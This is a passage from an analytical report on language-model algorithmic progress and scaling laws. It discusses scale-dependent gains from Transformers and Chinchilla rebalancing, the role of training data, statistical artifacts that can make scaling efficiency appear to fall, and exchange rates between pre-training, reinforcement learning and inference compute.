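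The second scale-dependent change was in how developers divide compute between model size and training text. Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 scaling laws recommended putting most extra compute into larger models. Hoffmann and colleagues corrected this in 2022, finding that size and text should grow in equal proportion, and trained a model called Chinchilla that way. Gundlach and colleagues took Hoffmann and colleagues' loss formula as correct and used it to calculate how much compute a developer would waste by following the Kaplan rule, without running an experiment on this change.

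The loss formula gives a waste factor of about 1.2 at 10^20 FLOP, 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22 and 18 at 10^24. These are upper-end estimates of the actual waste, since it is unclear how closely developers followed either rule. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, was less unbalanced than the Kaplan rule would have made it, and the formula gives it a waste factor of about 3, compared with 11 under the rule.

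An extrapolation to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, gives a 352-fold gain from switching from LSTMs to Kaplan-style Transformers. Chinchilla rebalancing multiplies that by 3.7, and all the scale-independent changes together multiply it by another 2.6, for a total of about 3,360-fold. The Transformer switch and Chinchilla rebalancing, which both depend on scale, account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. At 10^16 FLOP, the total gain could be only about 20-fold, which is less than the improvement in hardware over a decade.

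The reconstruction accounts for most of the 22,000-fold gain that the 2024 paper found for 2012 to 2023, but leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained. Better data, improved tokenizers (which divide text into pieces) and many small innovations could all have contributed to the remainder.

Epoch AI objects that the result relies on very small experiments. The LSTM runs stopped below 10^17 FLOP, so the 2023 figure requires extrapolating about five orders of magnitude. Epoch AI was responding to an earlier version, which put the gain at more than 20,000-fold at 10^23 FLOP, but the objection also applies to the newer figures. When Gundlach and colleagues made the difference between the two exponents 25% smaller or larger, keeping the curves fixed at 10^16 FLOP, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the gain, but the exact total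 is too uncertain for a forecaster to rely on.

The LSTM exponent may also be too low. Researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers well but have published little on scaling LSTMs, so better tuning at each size could narrow the gap. Still, the experiments show the gap growing within the range they covered, which casts doubt on the usual assumption of a constant gain.

### Why the baseline matters

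When an innovation helps more at larger scale, the measured rate of software progress depends on which older algorithm serves as the baseline. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post revised in February 2026, gives an example. Suppose developers switched from LSTMs to Transformers in 2018 and never changed their algorithms again. If the Transformer's advantage grew tenfold by 2025 because models became larger, an analyst who used LSTMs as the baseline would report tenfold software progress, or 39% a year, even though the software had not improved since the switch.

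Gundlach and colleagues make the same point with a series of Transformers that use mixture-of-experts, a design that activates only part of the network for each token. As compute increases, these models' advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, while their advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at twofold.

The appropriate baseline for a forecast that uses effective compute is the method developers use now. A rate of algorithmic progress measured against LSTMs includes a benefit that developers already get whenever they train a larger Transformer. A slope fitted to Transformers also includes that benefit, so combining the rate and the slope counts it twice.

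The zero growth rate for mixture-of-experts may be too low. Gundlach and colleagues took a constant twofold gain from the literature instead of measuring it. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies that found larger gains, 7-fold at 10^22 FLOP and 20-fold at 10^20 FLOP. Despite their different estimates, both studies found that the gain grows with compute. Developers adopted mixture-of-experts widely only in the past few years, so it is a better candidate than the LSTM switch to explain a change of slope between recent eras.

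### The case for better data

A tenfold yearly gain in efficiency is hard to reconcile with how little model designs have changed. Epoch AI points out that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so this rate implies a million-fold gain between them. DeepSeek-V3 uses mixture-of-experts and newer forms of attention, but those changes seem far too small to account for a gain that large.

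Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that most of the improvement came from training data. Alibaba's Qwen3 has almost the same architecture and training setup as Llama 2 but performs far better. Millidge attributes this to larger datasets with much more synthetic mathematics, code and question-answering, chosen to match the skills benchmarks test. Companies also pay experts to write problems and worked answers, and two suppliers of such data, Scale AI and Surge AI, each had around $1 billion in revenue. Millidge says the argument rests mainly on experience, and proposes testing it by training old and new model designs on old and new data with the same compute.

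In a small experiment for *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) chose one public training recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models on combinations of the two with up to 10^19 FLOP. Because the training texts differed, they compared the models by their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks instead of by loss. At the largest compute budget, switching from the 2019 data to the 2025 data improved scores as much as a 12-fold increase in compute, while switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe matched a 3.7-fold increase.

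Patel and Han describe the two gains as mostly independent because separate, additive effects for data and recipe explained 88% of the variation in scores. In compute terms, however, the gains overlap considerably. Patel and Han estimate that both changes together give a 1.57-fold gain a year, or about 15-fold over six years, whereas multiplying the separate gains of 12 and 3.7 gives 44. The 88% figure is also less certain because it comes from a single run of each combination.

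The combined rate is about half that of the 2024 paper. Patel and Han give several reasons, including that their models were small and that they tested no tokenizer improvements. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* reaches a similar rate from the fall in the cost of matching GPT-2. Nanochat, a small open project, does this for about $73, compared with roughly $43,000 in 2019. The post suggests that the 600-fold saving could be 6-fold from hardware, 2.5-fold from more efficient use of chips, 5-fold from learning algorithms and 8-fold from data. The last two make 40-fold over seven years, or 1.7-fold a year. The split is a guess, but it shows that a large fall in cost can be consistent with modest gains in compute efficiency.

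How useful a dataset is also depends on the benchmark. In Patel and Han's results, the Pile, a 2020 collection, did much worse than the older OpenWebText. The Pile contains scientific papers, code, patents and legal opinions, which probably help little on multiple-choice questions about ordinary English. It might have done better than OpenWebText on a coding benchmark. Part of what looks like software progress may therefore be a closer match between training data and benchmarks, which might not carry over to other work.

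Better filtering may also help small models more than large ones, because a small model has little capacity to spare for bad text, whereas a large one can learn from almost any text. Strict filtering leaves less text, so a large model must be trained on it many times. Forethought cites a paper that found that filtering was harmful once compute was high enough. Patel and Han think their gains from better data might shrink with scale. They add that many improvements to model design mattered mainly because they made large training runs possible, which their experiment couldn't measure.

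Gundlach and colleagues did not test any datasets. They estimated from earlier studies that data selection gives at most a 3-fold gain, but left this out of their total because they considered it too uncertain. Their results therefore overlap less with Patel and Han's than they seem to. Gundlach and colleagues cover architecture and the division of compute since 2012, measured by loss, while Patel and Han cover data and recipes since 2019, measured by benchmark scores.

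Recent history gives some support to the data explanation. Epoch AI observed in early 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Scale-dependent innovations can't easily explain that improvement, because they produce further gains only when compute grows. Better data can explain it, although reinforcement learning and inference compute also changed over the same period.

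### What each explanation means for separate eras

If software progress cuts the compute needed by the same share at every scale, models from different eras should lie on parallel lines. An analyst should then fit one slope for all eras and a separate level for each. Estimating a separate slope for each era would add noise without correcting any error, while fitting a single line to all eras would mix software progress into the slope. The stable slope that Mertens and colleagues found from 2022 to 2025 is consistent with parallel lines.

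Scale-dependent innovations would make the later lines steeper, and only models trained with the newer method would then be a good guide to the future. But the largest of these innovations, the Transformer, came too early to separate the eras compared here, since GPT-2 and every later model in METR's series are Transformers. Changes to the Transformer since 2017 raised the exponent only from 0.089 to 0.093, or about 4%.

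Chinchilla rebalancing came at a more useful date, between GPT-3 and the later human-feedback models. Under Gundlach and colleagues' formula, a developer who followed the Kaplan rule through a 100-fold increase in compute, from 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP, would have gained only as much as a Chinchilla-style developer gains from a 19-fold increase. The later era's slope would therefore be about 56% steeper. The true effect was probably smaller, because GPT-3 departed so far from the Kaplan rule. The rebalancing was also a one-time correction, so the steeper slope may last, but there is no reason to expect it to steepen again for the same reason.

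Better data could change both the height and the slope of the fitted lines. Data aimed at particular skills would raise scores on some benchmarks and leave others unchanged, as in Zhang and colleagues' results, where the mathematics boundary kept rising while four others barely moved. If filtering mainly helps small models, the later era's line would also be flatter. An analyst might mistake that for a fall in the return on compute, when the newer small models had improved more than the large ones. Fitting each benchmark separately would help distinguish these two explanations.

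Selection bias could change the slope between eras even if the technology behaved identically in both. The slope would fall if the most efficient developers produced the largest runs in one era and developers trying to catch up produced them in the next. Fitting a separate intercept for each developer removes lasting differences between companies, but not the large differences between models from the same company.

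These explanations also imply different outcomes if compute growth slows. Suppose the growth rate halves on a logarithmic scale, from 4.5-fold to 2.1-fold a year. If software keeps improving at its old pace, frontier capability on Ho and colleagues' scale grows by 0.40 to 0.46 units a year instead of 0.55, depending on which slope in the first table is right. If all software gains depend on growing compute and slow in proportion, capability grows by only 0.275 units a year.

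A thousandfold longer time horizon is about 1.9 units away on that scale. It would take 3.4 years at the current pace, 4.1 to 4.7 years if only compute slowed, and 6.8 years if software slowed too. Whether software progress depends on compute growth therefore affects the date more than whether software's past rate was 3.5-fold or 22-fold a year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists the growth of algorithmic efficiency inside AI companies among the biggest unknowns that the companies' own data could help resolve.

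## How measurement can create an apparent drop in scaling efficiency

A line fitted only to models from the newest era can be flatter than a line fitted to all models, which makes extra compute look less effective, even if the true return on compute has not changed. Several features of the data can flatten a fitted line, and most of them have a stronger effect on a short era than on the full record.

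### Errors in the compute estimates

Many developers don't publish the training compute of their largest models, so many positions along the horizontal axis are estimates. Random errors push some models too far right and others too far left. The points spread out sideways, and the best-fitting line tilts towards the horizontal. Statisticians call this attenuation:

fitted slope = true slope × var(x) / (var(x) + var(error))

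Here var(x) is the variance of the true logarithm of compute, and var(error) is the variance of the estimation errors. Suppose the typical error is 0.3 orders of magnitude, or a factor of two. If the pooled models have a standard deviation of 1.5 orders of magnitude, the fitted slope is 96% of the true slope. Within one era, the standard deviation might be only 0.4 orders of magnitude, which would make the fitted slope 64% of the true slope.

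If the true slope were 0.694, the line fitted to the pooled data would have a slope of 0.67, and the line fitted to the era alone would have a slope of 0.44. Ten times the compute would seem to make the time horizon 4.6 times longer on the pooled line, but only 2.8 times longer on the era's line. If compute grows by 0.65 orders of magnitude a year, a thousandfold longer time horizon would seem 6.9 years away on the pooled line and 10.4 years away on the era's line.

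*Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II* (2025) notes that the bias remains even with infinitely many samples. Random errors in the capability scores are less harmful because they add scatter without changing the slope on average.

To check for attenuation, one can refit the line using only models whose developers publish the number of parameters and training tokens, because their compute is easy to calculate. One can also swap the axes and predict compute from capability. If the errors are random, the true slope lies between the ordinary fitted slope and that slope divided by R². For the pooled fit to time horizons, which has an R² of 0.73, the range is 0.69 to 0.95. In an era with an R² of 0.3, the upper limit would be more than three times the fitted slope.

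Errors that depend on the type of model can bend the line further. A distilled model's recorded compute leaves out the compute used to train its teacher. If a developer distils its small models, they look unusually efficient and the line becomes flatter. Ho and colleagues removed known distilled models from their main analysis. Synthetic data also takes compute to produce, and they could not tell how much of it had gone into recent models.

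### A weaker link between compute and release date

The pooled slope equals β + γδ, where β is the return on compute, γ is the yearly gain from software and δ is the number of years per tenfold increase in compute. Even if β and γ never change, the slope within an era can be lower than the pooled slope because δ can be much smaller within an era than across the whole record.

Suppose β is 0.4 and γ is 0.3. If compute grows steadily by 0.65 orders of magnitude a year, δ is 1.54 and the pooled slope is about 0.86. Within an era, developers release small and large models only months apart, so compute is a weak predictor of release date. If δ falls to 0.5, the fitted slope falls to 0.55, and the return on compute appears to have dropped by more than a third.

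A plausible era can easily have such a low δ. δ equals the correlation between date and compute, multiplied by the standard deviation of date and divided by that of compute. Release dates spread evenly over two years have a standard deviation of 0.58 years. If compute has a standard deviation of 0.4 and the correlation is 0.35, δ is about 0.5.

Errors in measured compute reduce the slope further. With the figures from the attenuation example, the pooled slope falls to 0.83, about twice the true β of 0.4, and the era's slope falls to 0.35, slightly below the true value.

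Ho and colleagues warn that a slope fitted to all models with known compute is likely to be too high. They prefer slopes from model families, where there is almost no software progress.

An analyst without suitable families can estimate δ in each era by regressing release date on compute, which requires no capability scores. If δ differs between eras, their slopes should differ too, and γδ gives the expected size of the gap.

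The more common remedy, adding release date to the capability regression, makes attenuation worse because the fit then estimates β only from the variation in compute that dates don't explain. If dates explain 90% of the variation in the pooled sample, the usable variance falls from 2.25 to 0.225. An error of 0.3 orders of magnitude then shrinks the estimate to 71% of β instead of 96%, so the true value of 0.4 appears as 0.29.

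### Samples that contain only the frontier

Analysts often study only the models that led the field when they came out. A model trained with little compute gets into such a sample only if its software is unusually good, while a model trained with much more compute can get in with ordinary software. The low-compute models in the sample therefore tend to have better software, which makes a line fitted to performance against compute too flat. For example, a line through only GPT-5 and Grok 4 would suggest that extra compute doesn't improve performance, because GPT-5 did about as well with far less compute.

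Leaving out the less capable models can greatly reduce the fitted slope of capability on compute. Suppose that compute explains half of the variation in capability within an era and that both are normally distributed. The fitted slope is then 53% of the true slope if the analyst keeps only the more capable half of the models, and 29% if the analyst keeps only the most capable tenth.

Selection affects the pooled line less because the standard for inclusion rises over the years. A model from 2020 only had to beat its contemporaries, so the full record still includes weak models trained with little compute. Within a single era the standard hardly changes, so selection removes most of the contrast between weak and strong models that the fit needs.

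Whitfill's formula for selection bias shows why a narrow range adds to the problem:

estimated β = true β × (1 + covariance / leftover variance)

Whitfill's formula uses the covariance between a model's scale and the quality of its software, and the leftover variance, which is the variation in scale that dates don't explain. Whitfill derived it for training data, but the same logic applies to compute. Choosing models by capability makes the covariance negative. If the covariance stays the same, halving the leftover variance doubles the share of the slope that disappears.

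Choosing models by compute is safer because it doesn't make the slope too low on average, provided the true relation is a straight line and the compute figures are accurate. But a sample of the ten largest training runs covers a narrow range of compute, which makes the slope less certain and increases any attenuation caused by errors in the compute figures.

The best check is to add models that were never at the frontier, especially small ones released in the same months as the frontier models. Where those are missing, it helps again to swap the axes and predict compute from capability. In the simple model above, choosing models by capability doesn't change the slope of this swapped fit. If the ordinary slope falls between eras but the swapped fit shows no drop in scaling efficiency, selection or compute errors are a likely cause.

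### Benchmark floors and ceilings

A benchmark score can't fall below zero or rise above 100%, so equal gains in capability produce unequal gains in score. Suppose each tenfold increase in compute adds 2 to the log-odds of a correct answer and a model trained with 10^23 FLOP scores 50%. The third column of the table gives the true log-odds. The last two columns describe a similar test with four answer choices, where guessing earns 25% and faulty questions limit even a perfect model to 95%.

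| Training compute (FLOP) | Score, range 0–100% | True log-odds | Score, range 25–95% | Log-odds of that score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 2% | −4 | 26% | −1.03 |
| 10^22 | 12% | −2 | 33% | −0.69 |
| 10^23 | 50% | 0 | 60% | 0.41 |
| 10^24 | 88% | 2 | 87% | 1.87 |
| 10^25 | 98% | 4 | 94% | 2.71 |

On the first test, models in an early era, from 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP, gain 38 points per tenfold increase in compute. In a later era, from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP, they gain 10 points. The apparent return falls by almost three quarters, although compute helps as much as before. Gains would look just as small in an era at the bottom of the test's scale, so moving away from the bottom can also create a false rise in efficiency.

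Converting scores to log-odds removes the apparent drop completely on the first test but only partly on the second. On the second test, the gain per tenfold increase in compute still falls from 1.47 to 0.84 at the top of the range, because the conversion assumes that scores can reach 100%. Before converting, the analyst has to subtract the score expected from guessing and account for the highest score actually achievable.

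Ho and colleagues acknowledge that real benchmarks have such limits, though scores in their main model can range from 0% to 100% on every benchmark. Combining many benchmarks reduces the problem, since easy tests can rank weak models and hard tests can rank strong ones. It doesn't remove the problem, and Ho and colleagues think they have overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, on which most models still score close to the floor.

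Zhang and colleagues fit the top and bottom of the curve to the data instead of fixing them in advance. Some tasks quickly reached a stable ceiling that depends on model size, but the ceiling for hard mathematics kept rising, so a curve that flattens in one period may rise again when training methods improve. A simpler safeguard is to compare eras only on benchmarks where models from both eras score well away from the top and bottom of the curve.

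### The choice of capability scale

Even without floors and ceilings, a slope depends on how the analyst spaces capability levels. Suppose three models trained with 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP have time horizons of 10, 40 and 120 minutes. Each of the scales below ranks them in the same order.

| Capability scale | Gain from 10^23 to 10^24 | Gain from 10^24 to 10^25 | Apparent return on compute |
|---|---|---|---|
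| Minutes | 30 | 80 | Rising |
| Logarithm of minutes | 0.60 | 0.48 | Falling |
| Fifth root of minutes | 0.51 | 0.51 | Constant |

The fifth root has no independent justification, but it is consistent with all the measurements. The scales also give different forecasts. At 10^26 FLOP, a straight line through the three models predicts a horizon of 167 minutes on the first scale, 436 minutes on the second and 293 minutes on the third.

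Analysts usually put time horizons on a logarithmic scale, for the good practical reason that the trend is then close to a straight line. This also avoids counting each doubling of the horizon as much as all earlier progress combined, as a scale in minutes would. But neither reason shows that equal steps on the logarithmic scale are equal advances. If tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI systems, as Fithian found, the time horizon of a steadily improving model series would rise quickly through that range and then seem to slow down, which an analyst could mistake for falling returns.

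The ECI also assumes that scores on every benchmark follow the same S-shaped curve, differing only in position and steepness. The curve treats a rise from 50% to 88% on a benchmark as equal to a rise from 88% to 98%. Scores on tests of common sense, competition mathematics and long programming tasks may not all fit this shape. Since early models were mostly tested on older benchmarks and reasoning models on newer ones, a difference in curve shape between benchmarks could look like a difference between eras.

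Replacing the sigmoid with another reasonable S-shaped curve would shift individual models' positions but would probably leave the long rise in AI capability in place, so for the broad trend the data support more than rankings. A change in slope is more fragile because it depends on comparing two distances on the capability scale, and modestly stretching part of that scale can create or remove the change.

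An analyst should therefore refit the eras on several plausible scales and distrust a drop that appears on only one of them. The analyst can also avoid the problem by estimating how much compute an earlier-era model would need to match a later one, rather than how much more capable the later model is. This only requires deciding when two models are equally good, so stretching the scale doesn't change the estimate.

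### Training on the test task

Later models may also have had more practice at the kind of question used in benchmarks. A developer might add question-and-answer examples to pre-training, or choose a mix of text because it raises benchmark scores. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, distinguish this from cheating, in which the test questions themselves leak into the training data. They consider such training legitimate, or at least unavoidable, but it makes comparisons between periods misleading.

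They compared 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, divided into those trained before and after November 2023. They chose that date because technical reports began to mention such practices around then, and moving it by a few months made little difference. At equal pre-training compute, the newer models scored 7 percentage points higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

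Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then gave every model the same extra training. They used about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. The older models improved far more than the newer ones. Afterwards, the newer models led by only half a point on each benchmark, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

Compute predicted scores even better after equal practice than before, with R² rising from 0.94 to 0.99 on MMLU and from 0.90 to 0.96 on GSM8K. The models therefore remained distinguishable, which counts against the possibility that equal practice hid a real advantage by bringing all the models up to the same level.

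A second experiment required no extra training. In the usual form of MMLU, the model picks one of four lettered answers. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues instead checked which answer the model scored as the most likely continuation of the question, the newer models' lead shrank from 7 points to about 1. ARC and HellaSwag normally use the continuation method, and newer models had almost no lead on them. When the researchers rewrote those questions as lettered choices, the newer models led by 12 and 11 points.

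On MMLU, then, most of the newer models' advantage came from being better at answering multiple-choice questions. The GSM8K result is harder to dismiss as a measurement problem, because solving mathematics problems is useful in itself. But it suggests that a small amount of targeted training can supply the skill, so gains on GSM8K are weak evidence of progress on other kinds of work.

These results may also explain part of the level shift that Mertens and colleagues found on MMLU-Pro. The shift appeared in models released after September 2023, so the dates match closely, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues report that the problem extends to MMLU-Pro.

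Their regression gives older and newer models the same slope, so it measures only a constant gap in scores between them. But practice can also change the slope, by raising small models' scores above chance. Before practice, the older models did no better than guessing on MMLU until their training compute reached about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. After 64,000 practice examples, this threshold fell to 5.6 × 10^20 FLOP.

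Suppose a model trained with 10^24 FLOP scores 65% with or without practice, and guessing scores 25%. Without practice, scores rise from 25% to 65% over 1.9 orders of magnitude of compute, or 21 points per tenfold increase. With practice, the same rise spans 3.3 orders of magnitude, or 12 points per tenfold increase. Practice therefore lowers the slope by more than 40%, even though it improves the small models and makes none worse.

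The remedy is to tune all models on the same task data before comparing eras. This uses little compute compared with pre-training, but it requires access to the models' weights, which rules out most frontier models. For multiple-choice tests, the continuation method is a substitute that uses even less compute.

### A historical case: Kaplan and Hoffmann

Kaplan and colleagues in 2020 and Hoffmann and colleagues in 2022 disagreed about how quickly the best model size grows with compute. Kaplan and colleagues found that it grew with compute to the power of 0.73, and Hoffmann and colleagues found a power of 0.50. Their estimates of the return on compute also differed. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss fell with compute to the power of 0.057, while in Hoffmann and colleagues' data the reducible part of the loss fell with a power of 0.155 to 0.178, depending on who fits the data. Later work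 traced most of the disagreement to measurement, but a reader comparing the two estimates could have concluded that compute had become about three times as effective in two years.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, found two mutually reinforcing causes of the difference between the two laws. Kaplan and colleagues left out embedding parameters, which store a list of numbers for each word or word piece, and they studied mostly small models. Embeddings are a negligible share of a large model's parameters, but they make up half the total in a model with about 10 million other parameters.

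To test this explanation, Pearce and Song used the formula fitted to Hoffmann and colleagues' data to simulate what Kaplan and colleagues would have seen. They generated training curves for 20 models in Kaplan and colleagues' size range, leaving out the embeddings. The exponent for model size was between 0.74 and 0.78, close to Kaplan and colleagues' 0.73, and the exponent for loss was between 0.066 and 0.069. Pearce and Song also trained five tiny models. For these, the exponent for model size was 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

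Part of the gap in the loss exponents arises because Hoffmann and colleagues' formula includes an irreducible loss, while Kaplan and colleagues' formula lets the loss fall towards zero. If the irreducible loss is 1.82 and the true exponent is 0.178, a line fitted without the irreducible loss would have an exponent of about 0.070 where the loss is 3.0, but only 0.031 where it is 2.2. An analyst who split such data into an early era of weak models and a later era of strong ones would see scaling efficiency fall by more than half, even though the true exponent had not changed.

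Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, approached the same question with more than 900 training runs. They first reproduced Kaplan and colleagues' unadjusted result, an exponent of 0.88, and then corrected one feature of the method at a time:

| Setup | Exponent on OpenWebText2 | Exponent on RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction of the 2020 method | 0.86 | 0.84 |
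| Counting the compute of the last layer | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Shortening the warmup for small models | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Matching the learning-rate decay to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tuning the optimizer for each size, without decay | 0.52 | 0.50 |

Warmup is the opening phase of training, in which the learning rate gradually increases. Kaplan and colleagues used the same long warmup for every model, so some small models reached their best stopping point before warmup ended. They also used batches so large that small models took only a few hundred training steps. Hoffmann and colleagues had suspected that the learning-rate decay was the problem, but correcting it made little difference.

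Both papers identify the parameter count as a cause, but Porian and colleagues give training settings a larger role. Their evidence on this point is stronger because they used about a thousand times as much compute as Pearce and Song did in their experiments, and tuned both batch size and learning rate.

Leaving the last layer out of the compute count causes an error that depends on model size, so attenuation from random errors doesn't account for it. Porian and colleagues estimate that the omission understates compute by about 10% for their largest models and about 90% for their smallest. Their models range from 5 million to 901 million parameters, or 2.3 orders of magnitude. If all the models trained on the same amount of text, their compute would also span 2.3 orders of magnitude, but these errors would make it appear to span 3.2. Spreading the same capability gain over that wider range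 would make the slope about 30% too low.

Poor training settings have the opposite effect. Shortening the warmup and tuning the optimizer greatly reduced the loss of small models but barely helped large ones. If developers train their small models poorly in an early era, the line for that era is therefore steep, and it flattens once they learn to train small models properly. The two errors nearly cancelled out in Kaplan and colleagues' loss curve. Porian and colleagues found that the loss curve from their reproduction nearly matched the fully corrected one, so the curve could look right even though the method was flawed.

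Researchers are still discussing which formula is right. *Skaling* (2026) compares Hoffmann and colleagues' formula with one that combines features of both laws. Both fit one set of training runs almost perfectly, with R² values of 0.995 and 0.998, but the combined formula's error was a third as large when predicting the loss of models beyond the sizes used for fitting. A close fit within the fitted range therefore can't show which slope is right.

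### Signs of a real change

Controlled experiments have found a real difference in slope between model designs. When Gundlach and colleagues compared LSTMs with Transformers, they tuned the learning rate for each design as the models grew and subtracted the irreducible loss before fitting the lines. These precautions remove several of the errors in Kaplan and colleagues' study, and the Transformers' advantage still grew with scale. Using the same procedure, they found almost no difference in slope between older and modern Transformers, so the procedure doesn't produce a difference in every comparison.

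If returns were falling, the later era's advantage would shrink as compute grows. Suppose that at 10^24 FLOP a later model matches an earlier-era model that used four times as much compute. If the later era's slope is 30% lower, the advantage falls to twofold at 10^25 FLOP and disappears at 10^26. Under a level shift, it would stay fourfold. Rescaling capability cannot change these ratios, so they are better evidence than a comparison of slopes.

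If the drop in scaling efficiency is real, it should appear in several model families with published compute figures, including families whose small models were trained without help from larger ones. It should also persist after all the models have received the same training on the test tasks. If the drop appears only among frontier models, or only on benchmarks where scores are near the maximum, a measurement effect is the more likely cause.

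Zhang and colleagues test a curve fitted to one period on models from the next. This method could also help if the curve ran through the median instead of near the top of the range, where a decline barely shows. If returns had fallen, clearly more than half of the newer models would lie below the old curve at high compute, and a smaller share would lie below it at low compute.

The clearest sign of a real drop would be if the lines for the two eras crossed, with later small models doing better than earlier ones trained with the same compute and later large models doing worse. No change of performance scale could then make the lines parallel. But software progress lifts the whole later line, which makes a crossing unlikely even when returns are falling, so the absence of one is weak evidence that returns have held up.

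## Reinforcement learning and inference as new uses of compute

The best reason to fit reasoning models separately is that a single compute figure no longer sums up the computing behind a model's abilities, a problem that has little to do with measurement error. Until 2024, nearly all of a model's training compute went into pre-training, so the one number on the horizontal axis was enough. Developers of frontier models now also use large amounts of compute for reinforcement learning (RL), and the models use far more compute on each answer. As a result, two models with the same compute figure can differ greatly in capability.

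### Capability with three inputs

A simple formula separates the three uses of compute:

capability = constant + a × log10(P) + b × log10(R) + c × log10(I)

P is pre-training compute, R is RL compute and I is the inference compute spent on a task. The coefficients a, b and c are the gains in capability from a tenfold increase in P, R and I respectively. The usual chart plots capability against P + R and leaves out I. This approach worked while R was tiny and answers were short.

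Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, made comparisons in October 2025 that imply b = a/3 and c = 2a/3. The table applies these values to four models with the same total training compute. The last column shows how much the first model's pre-training compute would have to increase to match each model's capability.

| Pre-training share | RL share | Length of answers | Equivalent increase in pre-training |
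|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 1× | 1× |
| 50% | 50% | 1× | 1.9× |
| 99% | 1% | 30× | 9.7× |
| 50% | 50% | 30× | 18× |

All four models would have the same horizontal position on the usual chart, but the gap between the first and the last is equivalent to nearly two years of compute growth at 0.65 orders of magnitude a year.

RL compute is also hard to compare with pre-training compute because researchers often report it in GPU-hours. RL uses chips less efficiently than pre-training because much of the time goes into generating text. By one rough estimate, pre-training performs about four times as many operations as RL in the same chip time.

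### Ord's exchange rates

Ord started from a chart that OpenAI published with o1. One panel plots accuracy on AIME, a mathematics contest, against RL compute, and the other plots it against inference compute. OpenAI left the numbers off the horizontal axes, but Ord judged that each covers about two orders of magnitude. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% takes 10,000 times as much RL compute, which is twice as many orders of magnitude as with inference. The ratio is also about two when accuracy is measured in log-odds, so the limits of 0% and 100% on the test score don't explain it.

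A chart from the launch of o3 gave a similar slope. It covers the training of both o1 and o3, and shows accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% over four orders of magnitude of RL compute. Ord also compared scores at different answer lengths. o3, trained with about ten times o1's RL compute, did about as well as o1 would if o1 used three times as many tokens. GPT-5 had a similar lead over o3 on two other benchmarks. That fits the pattern if GPT-5 used ten times as much RL compute as o3, but Ord had to assume that figure.

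To compare RL with pre-training, Ord used estimates by Andy Jones and Epoch AI that a 100-fold increase in training compute improves performance about as much as a 1,000-fold increase in inference compute. Matching that improvement with RL takes twice as many orders of magnitude as with inference, or a 1,000,000-fold increase. Each model from GPT-2 to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much pre-training compute as its predecessor, so by these estimates a comparable step through RL alone would need a million times as much RL compute.

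This last link is the weakest, and Ord calls it an educated guess. Jones studied AlphaZero agents in two-player games, as Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) note in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*. The calculation therefore combines accuracy on a mathematics contest with an exchange rate based partly on board games. The RL training curves also come from a single company. If o1's answers grew longer during training, its RL curve includes some of the benefit of inference, and RL itself is weaker than Ord's figures imply.

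Ord separately argues that RL is likely to be inefficient because it provides little information per token. Late in pre-training, a model can learn roughly 3 bits from each token of text. A pass-or-fail reward supplies at most one bit per attempt, and an attempt can take more than 10,000 tokens. These figures are upper limits, however, and Ord concedes that bits differ in value, since learning whether a solution worked may matter more than learning the exact wording of a hastily written internet comment.

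### Why the first RL gains were cheap

Scaling RL was still worthwhile at these rates because it started from very little compute. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek's R1-Zero used 100,000 GPU-hours of RL, or 3.75% of its pre-training compute. By July 2025, a chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 used as much compute for RL as for pre-training. The next table holds pre-training compute fixed and increases RL compute tenfold at each step, using Ord's value for b.

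| RL compute as a share of pre-training | Increase in total training compute | Apparent gain per tenfold increase in the total (pre-training = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% to 10% | 1.09× | 9.0 |
| 10% to 100% | 1.8× | 1.3 |
| 100% to 1,000% | 5.5× | 0.45 |
| 1,000% to 10,000% | 9.2× | 0.35 |

The true return on RL is the same in every row, but plotting these models against total training compute would give a very steep line for the early reasoning era and a shallow one later. A fit to the early models alone would greatly overstate the gains from more compute.

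Developers can also scale pre-training and RL together. With b = a/3, the formula gives the highest capability when RL takes a quarter of training compute. If pre-training and RL then both grow tenfold, capability rises by a + b, a third more than from pre-training alone. So even at Ord's pessimistic rates, the line could be permanently steeper, as long as the gains from RL don't level off.

### RL curves from controlled experiments

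Khatri and colleagues tested whether the gains do level off, in experiments that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They fitted the share of problems a model solves to an S-shaped curve:

pass rate = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid / C)^B)

R0 is the starting pass rate, A is the ceiling, C is RL compute, Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets the steepness. When fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the paper's largest run, the curve correctly predicted performance at 100,000 GPU-hours.

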